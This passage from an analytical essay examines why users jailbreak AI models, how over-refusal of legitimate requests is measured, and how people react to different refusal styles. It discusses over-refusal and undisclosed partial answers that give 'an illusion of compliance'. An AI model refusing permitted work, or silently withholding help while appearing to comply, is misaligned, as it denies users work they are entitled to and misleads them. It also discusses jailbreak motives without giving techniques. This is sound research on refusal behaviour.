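Some people might refuse to take orders from a machine. Suri, Gächter and Kube (2026), in *AI Versus Humans as Authority Figures*, tested this in an online experiment with 977 people in the United States. Each participant started with 20 coins, worth 10 cents each, and lost one every second until they pressed a button to keep the rest. The rule was to wait to press it until a minus sign on the screen became a plus, which happened after 12 seconds.

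Obeying the rule therefore cost at least $1.20 out of a possible $2. Waiting benefited nobody, and there was no penalty for pressing early. The researchers told about half of the participants that ChatGPT had chosen the rule, and the rest that a fellow user of the recruitment site had.

Suri and colleagues found that 64.3% of participants obeyed ChatGPT's rule and 63.9% obeyed the person's, though the researchers had predicted that more would obey the person. Their analysis rules out a difference of more than 6.7 percentage points in either direction. Participants felt much less close to ChatGPT than to another user (3.9 against 5.7 on an 11-point scale), but this made no difference to the overall rate of obedience. Their general attitudes toward AI also didn't predict whether they obeyed.

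Suri and colleagues interpret this with a framework from *Why people follow rules*, which lists four motives: respect for rules for their own sake, incentives, other people's expectations, and concern for others. In the coins task, only the first and third give people a reason to obey. To separate the two, the researchers asked participants whether they would obey if different shares of other people disapproved of breaking the rule. When ChatGPT set the rule, 35% said they would obey regardless and 18% said they would never obey. Across all participants in that group, obedience rose from 44% when hardly anyone disapproved to 74% when nearly everyone did. So a user who spends time on a forum where everyone jailbreaks may feel less bound by a refusal than one who never sees jailbreaking discussed.

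In *Why people follow rules*, adding penalties and consequences for others increased obedience, but most of the obedience occurred without them. Users probably start with some of the same willingness to follow an AI company's rules, but the coins task doesn't show how much of it survives a refusal. Participants lost about a dollar to a pointless rule that implied nothing bad about them, whereas the novelist loses a chapter and may feel accused of something. The experiment also measured obedience, not perceived legitimacy. Nearly two-thirds of people obeyed a rule with no reason behind it, which suggests that obedience doesn't always depend on thinking a rule is justified.

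### A simple model of the decision

We can put these influences into one inequality. A person tries to circumvent a restriction when

*pB* − *C* − *qS* − *M* > *V*

where:

- *p* is the chance that the attempt succeeds (a probability here, not a price as in the television example)
- *B* is the value of the restricted output to that person
- *C* is the effort of trying
- *q* is the chance of punishment, and *S* is its severity
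- *M* is the inner cost of breaking a rule that the person sees as legitimate
- *V* is the value of the best permitted alternative

Suppose the novelist values her explicit scene at 10, thinks a jailbreak has a 50% chance of working, and puts the effort at 1. She sees a 1% chance of a ban, which she would count as a loss of 20. The tame version the model will write is worth 2 to her, and she has no respect for the rule, so *M* is 0. The left side is 5 − 1 − 0.2 = 3.8, which is more than 2, so she tries. Nobody has measured these values, so the numbers are only illustrative. In the table, one number changes at a time.

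| Change | Left side | *V* | Does she try? |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3.8 | 2 | Yes |
| She comes to respect the rule (*M* = 2) | 1.8 | 2 | No |
| The permitted version improves (*V* = 4) | 3.8 | 4 | No |
| The chance of a ban doubles (*q* = 0.02) | 3.6 | 2 | Yes |
| The chance of a ban rises to one in five (*q* = 0.2) | 0 | 2 | No |
| A better filter lowers her chance of success (*p* = 0.3) | 1.8 | 2 | No |

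Doubling the risk of a ban does little here because it only raises the risk from 1% to 2%. If the risk had started at 8%, doubling it would have stopped her. The example shows only that a threat has to become fairly likely before it matters, not that legitimacy works better than punishment.

It also shows that legitimacy mainly stops people who were close to giving up anyway. For someone who values the same output at 40, the left side is 18.8, and an *M* of 2 makes almost no difference. Respect for the rule has much less effect on people who badly want the output, unless that respect is equally strong.

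The inequality treats a doubled risk and a doubled penalty as equivalent, although the research that Tyler reviews finds that people respond more to the risk. It also treats the terms as independent, but a wave of bans could lower *M* by making users resent the company, and reactance could raise *B*. Most people also don't calculate anything before rewording a prompt. The inequality is useful for showing which term a change is supposed to affect.

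### What carries over from piracy

Getting around a restriction on everyday material is much like pirating a song. The user wants something ordinary, expects no serious punishment and doesn't think the act is very wrong. Better answers within the rules should therefore reduce attempts to get around them, as better legal access reduced piracy in some cases.

Experience probably matters in a similar way. If the novelist has already found a method that works nine times in ten and takes no effort, her left side is now 9 − 0.2 = 8.8, and she would choose a permitted version only if it were worth almost as much to her as the scene she wanted. The households that kept using BitTorrent when they had free television were in the same position. If the comparison with piracy holds, better answers will keep many people from learning to jailbreak but win back few of those who have learned.

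The comparison with piracy is weaker for punishment. Tyler's case against threats rests on the expense of watching people, which was also a problem for record companies. A company that hosts its own AI model already receives every message and can check them automatically with filters, so it can raise *q* much more cheaply than a police force or a record label. But a ban may be a small penalty for someone who can open another account, and a company that bans more people will also ban more who did nothing wrong. When people run an open-weight model on their own computers, the company can't see or punish anything they do. The inequality predicts that punishment will deter more people on hosted models than it did in piracy, and that some of those deterred will move to models that nobody monitors.

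### Output that nobody sells

A film studio can respond to piracy by selling people the film. The permitted alternative is then what they wanted, so *V* can come close to *B*. An AI company can do the same for some restrictions, for example by allowing explicit fiction for verified adults.

For other restrictions, a company has nothing comparable to sell. It shouldn't offer the public a recipe for a dangerous pathogen, for example, at any price. The best it can do is partial compliance, an answer that gives general information but leaves out details that could enable harm. That may satisfy a student who wants to know how viruses spread, but it is nearly useless to someone who wants the recipe. Improving access should therefore reduce attempts to get around restrictions where a safe answer meets most of the user's need, but have little effect where the user wants the dangerous details.

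Switching to a less restricted model is like going to a pirate site, except that it may be legal. Suppose an open-weight model would certainly write the novelist's scene but takes an evening to set up. With *p* = 1, *C* = 4 and no risk of punishment, the left side is 6. This is more than the 3.8 she expected from a first jailbreak, so she switches.

Respect for the original company can't do much to stop her, because she breaks none of its rules by using somebody else's model. If she believed the scene would hurt someone, she would have a reason not to write it with any model. This leads to a prediction that piracy research doesn't provide. Convincing users that a harm is real should reduce both jailbreaking and displacement, while more courteous refusals and a working appeals process should mainly reduce jailbreaking.

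### Harm to other people

Pirates cost rights holders money. Some AI output could help to kill people, and this changes what legitimacy can do.

Nagin and Telep doubt that politer policing reduces violence and theft, because the laws against these crimes have had lasting legitimacy regardless of how the police behave. An AI company's rule against helping with mass murder should have the same legitimacy. Nearly everyone accepts it before the company explains anything, so *M* is already high for most users. Those who still try to get around it will include curious people who don't believe the danger is real and researchers who think the rule shouldn't apply to them. They may also include a few who intend harm, and a kinder refusal won't make those few care that it is wrong.

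Counting attempts can then be misleading. Suppose 1,000 people try to get around a restriction on pathogens, and ten of them are malicious. The company publishes a better explanation, and 500 of the curious ones stop. If half of a film studio's pirates stopped, the studio would have about half as much piracy to worry about. The AI company's staff would have fewer cases to sort through, but the same ten malicious people would still be trying. For restrictions like this one, the inequality predicts that legitimacy will reduce the number of attempts, but that filters and detection will still have to stop the most dangerous people.

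### Mistakes and games

An AI can refuse any user by mistake, whereas a shop rarely refuses by mistake to sell someone a film. The closest equivalent in piracy is copy protection that stops a paying customer from playing what they bought. An AI user who knows that the company allows her request has little reason to feel guilty about getting around a mistaken refusal, so her *M* is close to zero even if she respects the company's rules.

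The company can also fix a mistaken refusal more completely than a studio can fix a thin catalog. Once the model writes the novelist's beating scene, the permitted alternative is exactly what she asked for, so *V* is 10 and no jailbreak can be worth more. Correcting mistaken refusals should remove nearly all attempts to get that output, a much larger effect than free television had on piracy, even in the households whose tastes it suited.

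Leaving mistaken refusals uncorrected could do harm beyond the requests they block. Some viewers apparently learned to pirate when NBC's shows left iTunes. Similarly, a novelist who learns a jailbreak for the beating scene can try it on the sex scene, with less effort and a better chance of success than a beginner. She may also decide that a company that gets the easy cases wrong deserves little deference on the hard ones. If so, users who meet more mistaken refusals should later try more often to get around restrictions that the company applied correctly.

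None of this applies to someone who jailbreaks a model for sport. Pirates also report some thrill in getting away with it, but they usually want the film. A hobbyist may have no use for the output at all, so *B* is zero and the inequality wrongly predicts that he won't try. It needs another term, *F*, for the enjoyment of trying, which he gets whether or not he succeeds. If *F* is 4 and the other values are as before, the left side is 4 − 1 − 0.2 = 2.8, and he tries.

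Better answers and fairer rules offer him nothing he wants, and a stronger filter may only give him a better puzzle. A permitted place to attack models might compete for his time, since it would raise his *V*. Lifting the restriction probably wouldn't help, because he could move on to another that is still in force.

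## How to count refusals of legitimate requests

Mistaken refusals may teach people to jailbreak, so a provider needs to know how many its model makes and who gets them. Researchers usually measure over-refusal by sending a model harmless requests that look dangerous. *Discern Truth from Falsehood* (2026) gives the example "How to kill a python process", a question about stopping a computer program. A model that reacts to the words "kill" and "python" will refuse it. The same paper explains that such refusals are common because training a model to refuse more harmful requests tends to make it refuse more of the harmless lookalikes too.

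Two older test sets, XSTest and OR-Bench, made this method standard, and *LLMs Prompted for Legal Context Refuse More* (2026) summarizes both. XSTest has 250 handwritten, harmless prompts. Its results suggested lexical overfitting, in which a model learns to react to certain words regardless of context. OR-Bench extended the idea to 80,000 prompts in ten categories. Current models pass nearly all of the classic tests, as *Door-in-the-Face Requests and Refusal Behaviour in Large Language Models* (2026) found for six models.

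A model that answers everything would get a perfect score on harmless prompts, so a useful test also includes harmful ones. That gives two error rates:

- the over-refusal rate, which is the share of legitimate requests that the model refuses
- the miss rate, which is the share of harmful requests that it helps with

*RefusalBench* (2026) tests 19 models on 141 biology prompts and adds a separate set of 15 prompts with no defensive or medical purpose. A well-aligned model should refuse at least 95% of these. Without this check, a model that refuses the dangerous 30% of biology questions looks the same as one that refuses 30% at random.

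### What counts as a refusal

Researchers can't read tens of thousands of replies, so they usually have another model label them. In *Synthetic Persona Pretraining* (2026), the judge model used OR-Bench's three labels: direct answer, direct refusal and indirect refusal. The over-refusal rate was the share of replies with either refusal label.

Other tests use different criteria. Anthropic counts the benign prompts that its model "declined to engage" with. OpenAI also checks whether a model adds excessive or judgmental caveats to an answer. *RefusalBench* treats an empty reply, or one that a provider's filter removed, as a refusal.

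Suppose a novelist asks for a scene in which a character is beaten, and the model writes one that ends before the first blow. A judge looking for indirect refusals might count this as a refusal. A search for phrases such as "I'm sorry" would miss it, and so might a test that checks only whether the model engaged with the request.

*ChatGPT Doesn't Trust Chargers Fans* (Li, Chen and Saphra, 2024) shows that the counting method can change which users seem to be refused least. The researchers sent over 225,000 requests to GPT-3.5, an old OpenAI model, from simulated users who first introduced themselves, and labeled the replies with both a judge model and a keyword search. Users who said they were teenagers got the fewest stock refusals, because the model tended to change the subject instead, so a keyword search alone would have made them seem the best-served age group. When changes of subject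 also counted as refusals, as they did under the judge model, the oldest users were the least likely to be refused censored information.

### Current figures

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 reports both error rates for prompts in 16 policy areas and seven languages. (Anthropic has since released Fable 5.2.) The company tested each model both with no system prompt, through the API (the interface that developers use), and with the system prompt from its consumer app, claude.ai. The miss rates below are 100% minus what Anthropic calls the harmless response rate.

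| Model | Miss rate, API | Miss rate, claude.ai | Over-refusal, API | Over-refusal, claude.ai |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fable 5.1 | 5.33% | 0.47% | 0% | 0.34% |
| Opus 5 | 3.66% | 1.46% | 0.09% | 0.47% |
| Sonnet 5 | 3.33% | 0.80% | 0.59% | 1.54% |
| Fable 5 | 3.06% | 0.46% | 0.01% | 0.59% |

For all four models, the app's instructions lowered the rate of unsafe answers and raised over-refusal. The tradeoff looks favorable for Fable 5.1, whose rate of unsafe answers fell by about 5 percentage points while over-refusal rose by a third of a point. But Anthropic grades answers to the harmful prompts strictly. In one case, the model declined to give an injection dose and then described how to make injecting safer. Many replies like this counted as unsafe even though they discouraged drug use.

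The same trade-off appears in coding. On cybersecurity tests, Anthropic found that Sonnet 5 refused malicious requests much more reliably than Sonnet 4.6 but refused more legitimate ones. But a better model can improve on both counts. According to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), Astra handled harmful requests more safely than GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 and was more helpful with legitimate ones.

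Anthropic's over-refusal test has little room left to measure progress. The 2025 *Claude 4 1 System Card* reports an over-refusal rate of 0.08% for Opus 4.1, with a margin of error of 0.09 percentage points. Anthropic also revises its tests between releases, so figures from different system cards aren't directly comparable.

### When most blocked requests are legitimate

Even with an over-refusal rate of 2%, a filter can block more legitimate requests than malicious ones if malicious requests are rare. Suppose users send 1,000,000 sensitive-looking requests, of which 1%, or 10,000, are malicious, and a filter blocks 95% of the malicious requests and 2% of the other 990,000. It blocks 9,500 malicious requests and 19,800 legitimate ones, so about 68% of the requests it blocks are legitimate.

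In general, if *b* is the share of requests that are malicious, *d* the share of those that the filter catches, and *f* the over-refusal rate, the legitimate share of blocked requests is

*f*(1 − *b*) / (*f*(1 − *b*) + *db*)

The table changes one number at a time.

| Change | Malicious requests blocked | Legitimate requests blocked | Legitimate share of blocks |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 9,500 | 19,800 | 68% |
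| Over-refusal rate falls from 2% to 1% | 9,500 | 9,900 | 51% |
| Filter catches 97.5% of malicious requests | 9,750 | 19,800 | 67% |
| Only 0.1% of requests are malicious | 950 | 19,980 | 95% |

Halving the over-refusal rate lets through 9,900 more legitimate requests, but about half of the blocked requests are still legitimate. The company would need an over-refusal rate of about 0.1% to reduce that share to one in ten. Halving the number of missed malicious requests barely changes the share, because so few requests are malicious.

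The second row assumes that the company improved the filter. If it made the filter less sensitive instead, more malicious requests would get through. For example, if the catch rate fell from 95% to 90%, the company would let through 500 more malicious requests and mistakenly block 9,900 fewer legitimate ones. That tradeoff is clearly worthwhile for song lyrics but probably not for pathogens.

The 1% is an assumption, but the point applies to real filters. *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5: The System Card*, a commentary on LessWrong, puts the share of ordinary queries that set off Fable 5's classifiers at about 5%, although the vast majority of requests aren't malicious. Its author wants Anthropic to cut this to 1% and then 0.1%, but accepts the company's reasons for worrying more about malicious requests that get through.

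In the original example, if everyone who hit a block were equally likely to look for a way around it, about two-thirds of the people looking would have had a legitimate request. Malicious users probably try harder, so the real proportion could be lower. Still, a company that sees a rise in jailbreak attempts shouldn't assume it is under attack.

Mistakes also add up for each user. At a 2% over-refusal rate, someone who sends 50 sensitive-looking but legitimate requests has a 64% chance of at least one mistaken refusal, if the errors are independent. At 1%, the chance is 39%. Even at these low rates, most people who often work with such material will eventually have a legitimate request refused.

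### Who gets the mistaken refusals

The errors aren't independent, and some people get far more of them than others. Proebsting, Anigboro and colleagues (2024), in *Identity-related Speech Suppression in Generative AI Content Moderation*, tested five automated moderation services, including ones from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. They used only text that the services should have allowed, and divided the error rate for text about each of nine identity groups by the overall error rate. A ratio above 1 means text about that group is wrongly flagged more often than average. For example, if a filter wrongly flags 2% of all harmless text but 3% of harmless text about disability, the ratio for disability is 1.5.

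Seven of the nine groups did worse, including men and white people as well as women, non-white people and LGBT people. The exceptions were straight people and Christians. The services also made different mistakes about different groups, tending to flag text about disability as self-harm and text about non-Christian religions as hateful or violent. A disabled novelist writing about her own life could therefore be mistakenly blocked more often than the average suggests, for a stated reason that many people would find insulting.

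Proebsting and colleagues studied what the text was about, while Li and colleagues varied who seemed to be asking. When simulated users asked GPT-3.5 to argue for a conservative position, it refused 44% of the time if they had described themselves as conservative and 76% if liberal. For liberal positions, it refused conservatives 68% of the time and liberals 40%. The model also treated fans of football teams with conservative supporters more like conservatives.

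These rates are much higher than ordinary users would have seen, because Li and colleagues kept only requests that the model refused for some simulated users and answered for others. They also found that women, younger users and Asian Americans got more refusals when asking for censored information. That result is less secure than the political one, because two sets of introductions that ChatGPT wrote for the *same* ethnic group could produce significantly different refusal rates for censored information. Some of the gap between groups may therefore come from chance differences in the introductions.

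Newer models seem to be less sensitive to identity. In *No for Some, Yes for Others*, Plaza-del-Arco, Röttger and colleagues (2025) tested 15 personas that varied by gender, race, religion and disability. They used 16 models, nine prompt wordings and three language tasks, such as judging whether a text is offensive. Personas affected refusals less in more capable models. The choice of model had a significant effect, especially on sensitive tasks, though some personas still raised the refusal rate in some models. Changing models may therefore help a user who gets too many refusals more than withholding personal details would, which makes displacement more attractive.

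How often a user is refused can also depend on their job. *Claude Opus 4.5: Model Card, Alignment and Safety*, another commentary on LessWrong, reports that Opus 4.5 refused 0.23% of benign requests overall, mostly ones about chemical weapons, cybersecurity and human trafficking. A caseworker who helps trafficking victims would therefore be refused more often than a travel agent.

Explaining the professional purpose of a request doesn't always prevent a refusal. *LLMs Prompted for Legal Context Refuse More* tested small models that organizations can run on their own computers and found that they refused more harmless requests when the prompt invoked legal authority. The paper cites a similar result from cybersecurity, where telling a model that the user had explicit authorization increased refusals. These findings may not apply to the largest models, but they complicate the usual advice to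 add context after a refusal.

Companies also deliberately make models more likely to refuse some users than others. OpenAI trained Astra so that the company can make it more cautious with users it has flagged as potentially high risk. One wrong flag can cause many mistaken refusals, and a test that sends every prompt from an unflagged account won't detect them.

### Refusals that change over time

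A count of refusals can go out of date within weeks. Dai and colleagues detected the unannounced changes on Israel and medication abortion by sending the same fairly neutral Wikipedia passages at regular intervals. If a model repeated a passage in July but refused to in September, the passage couldn't explain the change.

An overall refusal rate would have hidden the increase in refusals about abortion, because GPT-5 refused less than GPT-4.1 on almost every topic, as OpenAI had said it would. At about the same time, Texas legislators passed a bill that let people sue anyone who mails abortion medication to the state. Dai and colleagues mention the timing as something to investigate, but they don't show that the bill caused the change.

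Announced changes can be just as quick. *Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 Is Back With New Usage Limits And Safeguards* (Montti, 2026) reports that when Anthropic brought Fable 5 back worldwide at the start of July 2026, it added a new classifier that could cause more false positives. In August Anthropic loosened the biology filter, and in September it released Fable 5.1, which blocked significantly less defensive security work than Fable 5 had. Someone who gave up on Fable in July may therefore be objecting to a problem that Anthropic has since fixed, and refusal rates measured in June no longer apply to any current product.

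Comparing refusal rates from two dates requires using the same prompts and the same judge, and reporting each topic separately. Otherwise, a change in the test can be mistaken for a change in the model.

### Why users meet different rates

The largest gap between published refusal rates and what users experience comes from filters outside the model. Anthropic measured the over-refusal rates in the table above without the safeguards it uses in its products. Without them, Fable 5 refused 0.01% of benign requests through the API and 0.59% with the app's system prompt. The finished product also had the classifiers that hand flagged prompts to a weaker Opus model. According to *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, an article from DeepLearning.AI, developers using the API got an outright refusal instead unless they had set up a fallback.

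The testing firm Artificial Analysis found that Fable 5 fell back to Opus on about 8% of the tasks in its general index, mostly science questions, according to the same article. Another firm, Vals AI, reported refusals on nearly all biology and cybersecurity questions. Anthropic's early figure was much lower, with fallbacks in under 5% of sessions, according to Interconnects' *Claude Fable 5 and new AI safety fables*.

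These numbers can all be right, since they measure different things. A session can contain many requests, and Anthropic's users mostly weren't taking science exams. Some of the fallbacks were also correct under Anthropic's rules, so none of these figures is an over-refusal rate. But a developer who read only "0.01%" would badly underestimate how often Fable 5's users failed to get an answer from Fable 5. (Vals AI published two scores for the model, one that included Opus's answers and one that counted every refusal as a failure, which seems a sensible way to report a layered product.)

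The mix of requests in a test can instead make refusals look more common than they are. OpenAI builds its tests from conversations that its existing models handled badly, and warns that the error rates don't represent average traffic. A person who uses Astra for recipes and spreadsheets will be refused far less often than in those tests.

Most tests also stop after one message. *Beyond Over-Refusal* (2025) ran four models through 30 harmless scenarios of 20 prompts each and found that refusals rose as the conversations went on. The method may explain part of the rise. The prompts followed a fixed script instead of adapting to the model's replies as a real user would, so later prompts made less sense when the replies departed from the script.

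Longer exchanges don't always produce more refusals. *Tool Mediation Alters Refusal Mechanisms in Large Language Models* (2026) compared single replies with multi-step tasks for eight models. The refusal rates differed by about six percentage points on average, but half the models refused more on the multi-step tasks and half refused less. The tasks were harmful, so the result is only indirect evidence about over-refusal. A provider that wants to know how often its models refuse legitimate requests in long conversations will have to measure refusals in its own.

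Finally, people who get refused may stop asking. Suppose a service has 1,000 users who each send 20 requests a week. 100 of them are biologists, and the service wrongly blocks half of their requests. That makes 1,000 mistaken blocks in 20,000 requests, or 5%. If the biologists leave, the rate falls to zero, even though the company has fixed nothing. The same happens if they stay but ask only about other things. A falling refusal rate shows improvement only if the people who used to get refused are still sending the same kinds of requests.

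### The provider's rule as the yardstick

These counts of over-refusal all depend on someone deciding which requests are legitimate. A company that does the counting normally applies its own rules. Anthropic defines a false positive as a use "the classifier is not intended to block", so a block the company intended doesn't count as one, however unreasonable it seems to the user.

Changing the rule therefore changes the count. Fable 5's safeguards blocked requests to find security flaws in source code. Anthropic allowed such requests for Opus 5 in July 2026 and for Fable 5.1 in September. A block that was correct under the old rule would be a mistake under the new one. Anthropic still blocks searches for flaws in compiled programs, the form in which most software ships, because attackers use that technique more often. It acknowledges that some people have innocent reasons for such searches,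 but it doesn't count blocking them as a false positive.

Only one of the novelist's two refused chapters, the beating scene, adds to the over-refusal rate. A company could lower its over-refusal rate by forbidding more, because requests that used to be legitimate would no longer be counted.

To count refusals that follow the rule but seem unreasonable, a company needs an outside standard. Proebsting and colleagues used one for fiction when they ran film and television content through the moderation services. They found that the services were likely to flag violence that would be acceptable in a film rated PG-13, which American cinemas let children watch without an adult. A provider could report how often it flags such content next to its over-refusal rate, and a large gap between the two would suggest that its users are objecting to the rule and not to the filter's mistakes. Requests about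 pathogens and software flaws have no public rating system, so the company would have to ask outside experts which ones it ought to allow.

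## How users judge refusals and what they do next

A refusal rate shows how often a model declines but not how users react, and the wording of a refusal can affect their reaction a good deal. A chatbot that won't write the novelist's beating scene as requested could refuse briefly, give a reason, suggest a different scene, or write a version that stays vague about the violence.

### Five replies to the same question

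In *Let Them Down Easy!*, Zheng, Hu and colleagues (2025) had 480 people in the United States rate eight chatbot replies each (3,840 sets of ratings). The users' questions were neutral, and the researchers gave participants a motive to imagine for each one. One question was how to make fire without matches. The harmless motive was preparing for a camping trip, and the harmful one was being able to burn the evidence of a planned crime.

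The replies came in five types:

- direct refusal, such as "I can't answer that"
- refusal with an explanation
- redirection, which declines but offers related information
- partial compliance, which gives general information without the details someone could act on
- full compliance

Each participant saw four full answers and one of each kind of refusal, and rated every reply on seven-point scales right after reading it. The averages below are calculated from Zheng and colleagues' regression results.

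| Reply | Satisfaction | Frustration | Would use it again | Transparency | Ethically appropriate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full compliance | 5.52 | 2.30 | 5.49 | 5.35 | 5.96 |
| Partial compliance | 4.11 | 3.41 | 4.28 | 4.41 | 5.34 |
| Explanation | 2.84 | 4.61 | 3.30 | 4.25 | 4.51 |
| Redirection | 2.78 | 4.57 | 3.24 | 3.58 | 4.25 |
| Direct refusal | 2.07 | 5.15 | 2.51 | 2.72 | 3.60 |

On every measure, partial compliance had less than half the negative effect of a direct refusal. For instance, satisfaction was 1.41 points lower than for a full answer when the AI partially complied, and 3.45 points lower when it refused directly.

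The table also allows a rough comparison between explaining a refusal and giving some actual help. Compared with a direct refusal, an explanation improved satisfaction by 0.77 points and partial compliance improved it by 2.04. An explanation gives the user none of what they asked for, so it can work only by making the refusal seem more justified. In the terms of the earlier inequality, it might raise *M*, the user's own reluctance to break the rule, while partial compliance raises *V*, the value of what the user can get with permission. Explanations came close to partial compliance on transparency, so participants noticed the reason and rated the chatbot as more open, but most of their dissatisfaction remained.

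As the study defined partial compliance, the replies never disclosed that anything had been left out. Zheng and colleagues describe the technique as creating "an illusion of compliance", yet participants rated it the most transparent of the four refusals. Participants judged each reply within moments and never had to use it. Someone who spends an hour trying to follow a deliberately vague answer might feel deceived, as many developers did when they learned that Anthropic planned to give weaker help on some requests without saying so. The study didn't test partial answers that disclosed their omissions.

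### Whether the motive matters

Zheng and colleagues found that the imagined motive explained almost none of the variation in satisfaction, frustration or willingness to use the chatbot again. What counted was whether the reply matched people's expectations of how much it should share. (That second finding is less informative than it sounds. Participants answered all these questions together, and someone annoyed by a reply will probably also say that it fell short of expectations.)

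The result for motive fits poorly with the idea that legitimacy drives people's reactions. If people accept refusals that seem justified, someone who wants to burn evidence should resent a refusal less than a camper does. If both resent it equally, they may be reacting to not getting what they asked for, in which case a fairer procedure wouldn't help much.

But the overall result combines two opposite effects. Adding the coefficients in a more detailed regression from the same study gives approximate averages for each combination of reply and motive.

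| Reply | Satisfaction, harmless motive | Satisfaction, harmful motive |
|---|---|---|
| Full compliance | 5.7 | 5.4 |
| Partial compliance | 4.1 | 4.1 |
| Explanation | 2.5 | 3.1 |
| Redirection | 2.7 | 2.9 |
| Direct refusal | 1.7 | 2.4 |

People with a harmful motive minded a direct refusal less than people with a harmless motive did, and they were slightly less pleased with a full answer. These differences nearly cancel out when averaged over all the replies.

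Zheng and colleagues draw the opposite conclusion, that refusals bothered people with harmful motives more. They base this on individual coefficients from a regression that also has a term for whether the chatbot treated the request correctly. The type of reply and the motive completely determine the value of that term, so the coefficients can't be interpreted individually. Their sums can be interpreted, and they indicate that refusals bothered people with harmful motives less.

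Motive does seem to matter in the direction that legitimacy predicts, but it changed ratings of a direct refusal by only about two-thirds of a point, while getting a full answer raised ratings by three or four points. The ethical ratings support a legitimacy account even less. Participants playing someone with a harmful motive thought it was more ethical for the chatbot to help them than to refuse. They rated a full answer 5.8 for ethical appropriateness and a direct refusal about 4.1, up from 3.1 when the motive was harmless.

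Motive probably had a small effect partly because the questions were mild. One asked about the benefits of a balanced diet, and the participant with a harmful motive imagined wanting the answer for a misleading diet advertisement. Refusing to answer that question would not protect anyone. The motives were also imaginary, and Zheng and colleagues couldn't confirm that participants kept them in mind. A study with requests for dangerous information might find a much larger effect.

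### When giving a reason helps

Wester and colleagues (2024), in *As an AI language model, I cannot*, ran two earlier studies, one about refusals due to technical limits and one about refusals due to policy. They compared a brief refusal that gave no reason with factual, opinionated and diverting ones. Participants found the brief refusal more frustrating than the others, and less useful, appropriate and relevant. They generally liked the diverting style, which steers the user toward something else. Zheng and colleagues adapted three of their replies from this work but found that redirection satisfied people no better than an explanation. How much people like redirection may depend on how close the substitute is to what they wanted.

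Even a good explanation for a refusal may stop working if people hear it too often. In *When AI Says "I Am Unable to Answer"*, Nahar, Lee and colleagues (2026) had 599 people rate 18 replies each. Some participants got no refusals, while others got two or four. The refusals either had no explanation or gave one of two reasons: the system couldn't find enough information, or it had found conflicting information.

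When participants got two refusals, giving a reason raised satisfaction with the refusals from 1.23 to 1.91 on a five-point scale. When they got four, it raised satisfaction only from 1.24 to 1.41, which could be chance. Nahar and colleagues suggest that people may take an occasional refusal as caution and repeated ones as incompetence. Repetition may also have made the reasons look like stock phrases, since participants who got four refusals read each reason twice.

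These refusals were about missing knowledge and didn't imply that anyone had asked for something improper, so the result may not carry over to safety refusals. If it does, a company can't make up for a high over-refusal rate with better explanations. Those explanations would give the least comfort to the people who most often run into mistaken refusals, such as biologists and caseworkers.

Participants with a strong dislike of uncertainty gave lower overall ratings to systems that refused. In all four groups that received refusals, people were more satisfied with false answers than with refusals, even though they rated the false answers as less accurate than the true ones. User satisfaction is therefore a poor guide to how often a model should refuse, because maximizing it would reward the model for giving false answers instead of refusing.

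### Votes between two chatbots

Users of Chatbot Arena, a public comparison site, ask their own questions rather than ones supplied by researchers, as in the experiments. A user sends a prompt to two models and votes for the better reply or declares a tie. Pasch (2025), in *LLM Content Moderation and User Satisfaction*, trained a classifier to find refusals in 49,938 of these comparisons. It separated "ethical" refusals, based on safety, law or propriety, from "technical" ones, such as replies that the model has no access to current gold prices.

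| Reply | Number | Wins | Losses | Ties |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal answer | 87,054 | 36% | 33% | 31% |
| Technical refusal | 3,202 | 16% | 46% | 39% |
| Ethical refusal | 2,655 | 8% | 51% | 41% |

Users preferred ethical refusals to a normal answer only 4% of the time, and technical refusals 13% of the time. Pasch suggests that ethical refusals can seem patronizing because they imply a judgment about the user, while technical refusals only state a limit of the model.

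Tone may explain part of the gap, but the two kinds of refusal also respond to different prompts. A model that quotes a gold price without access to live data may be making it up, so a voter has a good reason to prefer the model that declined. When one model refuses to write a rude joke and the other writes it, the voter probably wanted the joke. This difference in prompts could produce a gap even if voters didn't care about the tone of a refusal.

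Pasch also checked whether people were more forgiving of refusals when a request was clearly harmful. OpenAI's automated moderation service flagged 30% of the prompts that had led to ethical refusals. Refusals of flagged prompts won 11% of the time, compared with 7% for unflagged prompts, which included lighthearted jokes and questions about cheating in video games. The win rate was 15% when the prompt involved illegal acts and 5% when it involved violence.

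Pasch interprets this as evidence that people accept refusals more readily when they see a good reason for them. It could also result from comparing models in pairs. Two models are more likely to both refuse a clearly harmful prompt, and a refusal is much more likely to win against another refusal than against an answer. The win rates for flagged prompts don't adjust for this, so they support Pasch's interpretation less than they seem to.

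Among ethical refusals, replies that were one standard deviation longer won about 9 percentage points more often. This fits Wester and colleagues' finding that people dislike brief refusals, although Arena voters preferred longer replies in general. Staying closer to the topic of the prompt added about 1.6 points.

### Refusals that pass judgment

If people dislike feeling judged, the reason a model gives for refusing matters as much as whether it gives one. In *You Shouldn't Have Asked*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) applied linguistic theories of politeness to refusals. They sent 200 harmful prompts to 16 models and sorted the refusals by the reason given.

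| Reason | Share of refusals |
|---|---|
| The request is harmful, illegal or wrong | 70% |
| No reason | 23% |
| The company's rules forbid it | 6% |
| The model is unable to do it | 1% |

Telling a user "my guidelines don't allow that" places responsibility on the company, while "that would be harmful" faults the request and, by implication, the person who sent it. Claude Opus 4.6's refusals included an ethical reason 92% of the time.

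Models that OpenAI and Anthropic released in early 2024 apologized in more than 90% of their refusals, but by early 2026 the rate had fallen to between 0% and 4%. Zappavigna (2025), in *‘I’m sorry Dave, I’m afraid I can’t do that’*, found that chatbot refusals tend to raise the moral stakes even though they open with an apology. Models now make up for blunt refusals mainly by offering other help. In the tests by Li, Wang and colleagues, 55% of refusals offered help with something else, and 39% provided some.

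Giving an ethical reason has an advantage over citing company policy, because it tells people what the restriction is for. Someone asking how to hurt another person probably should hear that it is wrong. But the models also expressed disapproval in about 40% of their refusals about suicide and self-harm, where clinical guidance recommends a nonjudgmental attitude. Other refusals expressed sympathy in a way that could easily offend. When a user asked for instructions for a violent attack, one model suggested talking to a mental health professional.

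Li, Wang and colleagues suggest that the reason a model gives for refusing could affect whether people drop a request, lose trust in the model or rephrase. That would connect wording directly to circumvention, but they studied only what the models wrote, not how people responded. Their prompts were also all harmful, so the study didn't cover mistaken refusals. The novelist would presumably be more annoyed to be told that her scene is wrong than a would-be attacker would be to hear the same about his request.

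### Restrictions the public supports

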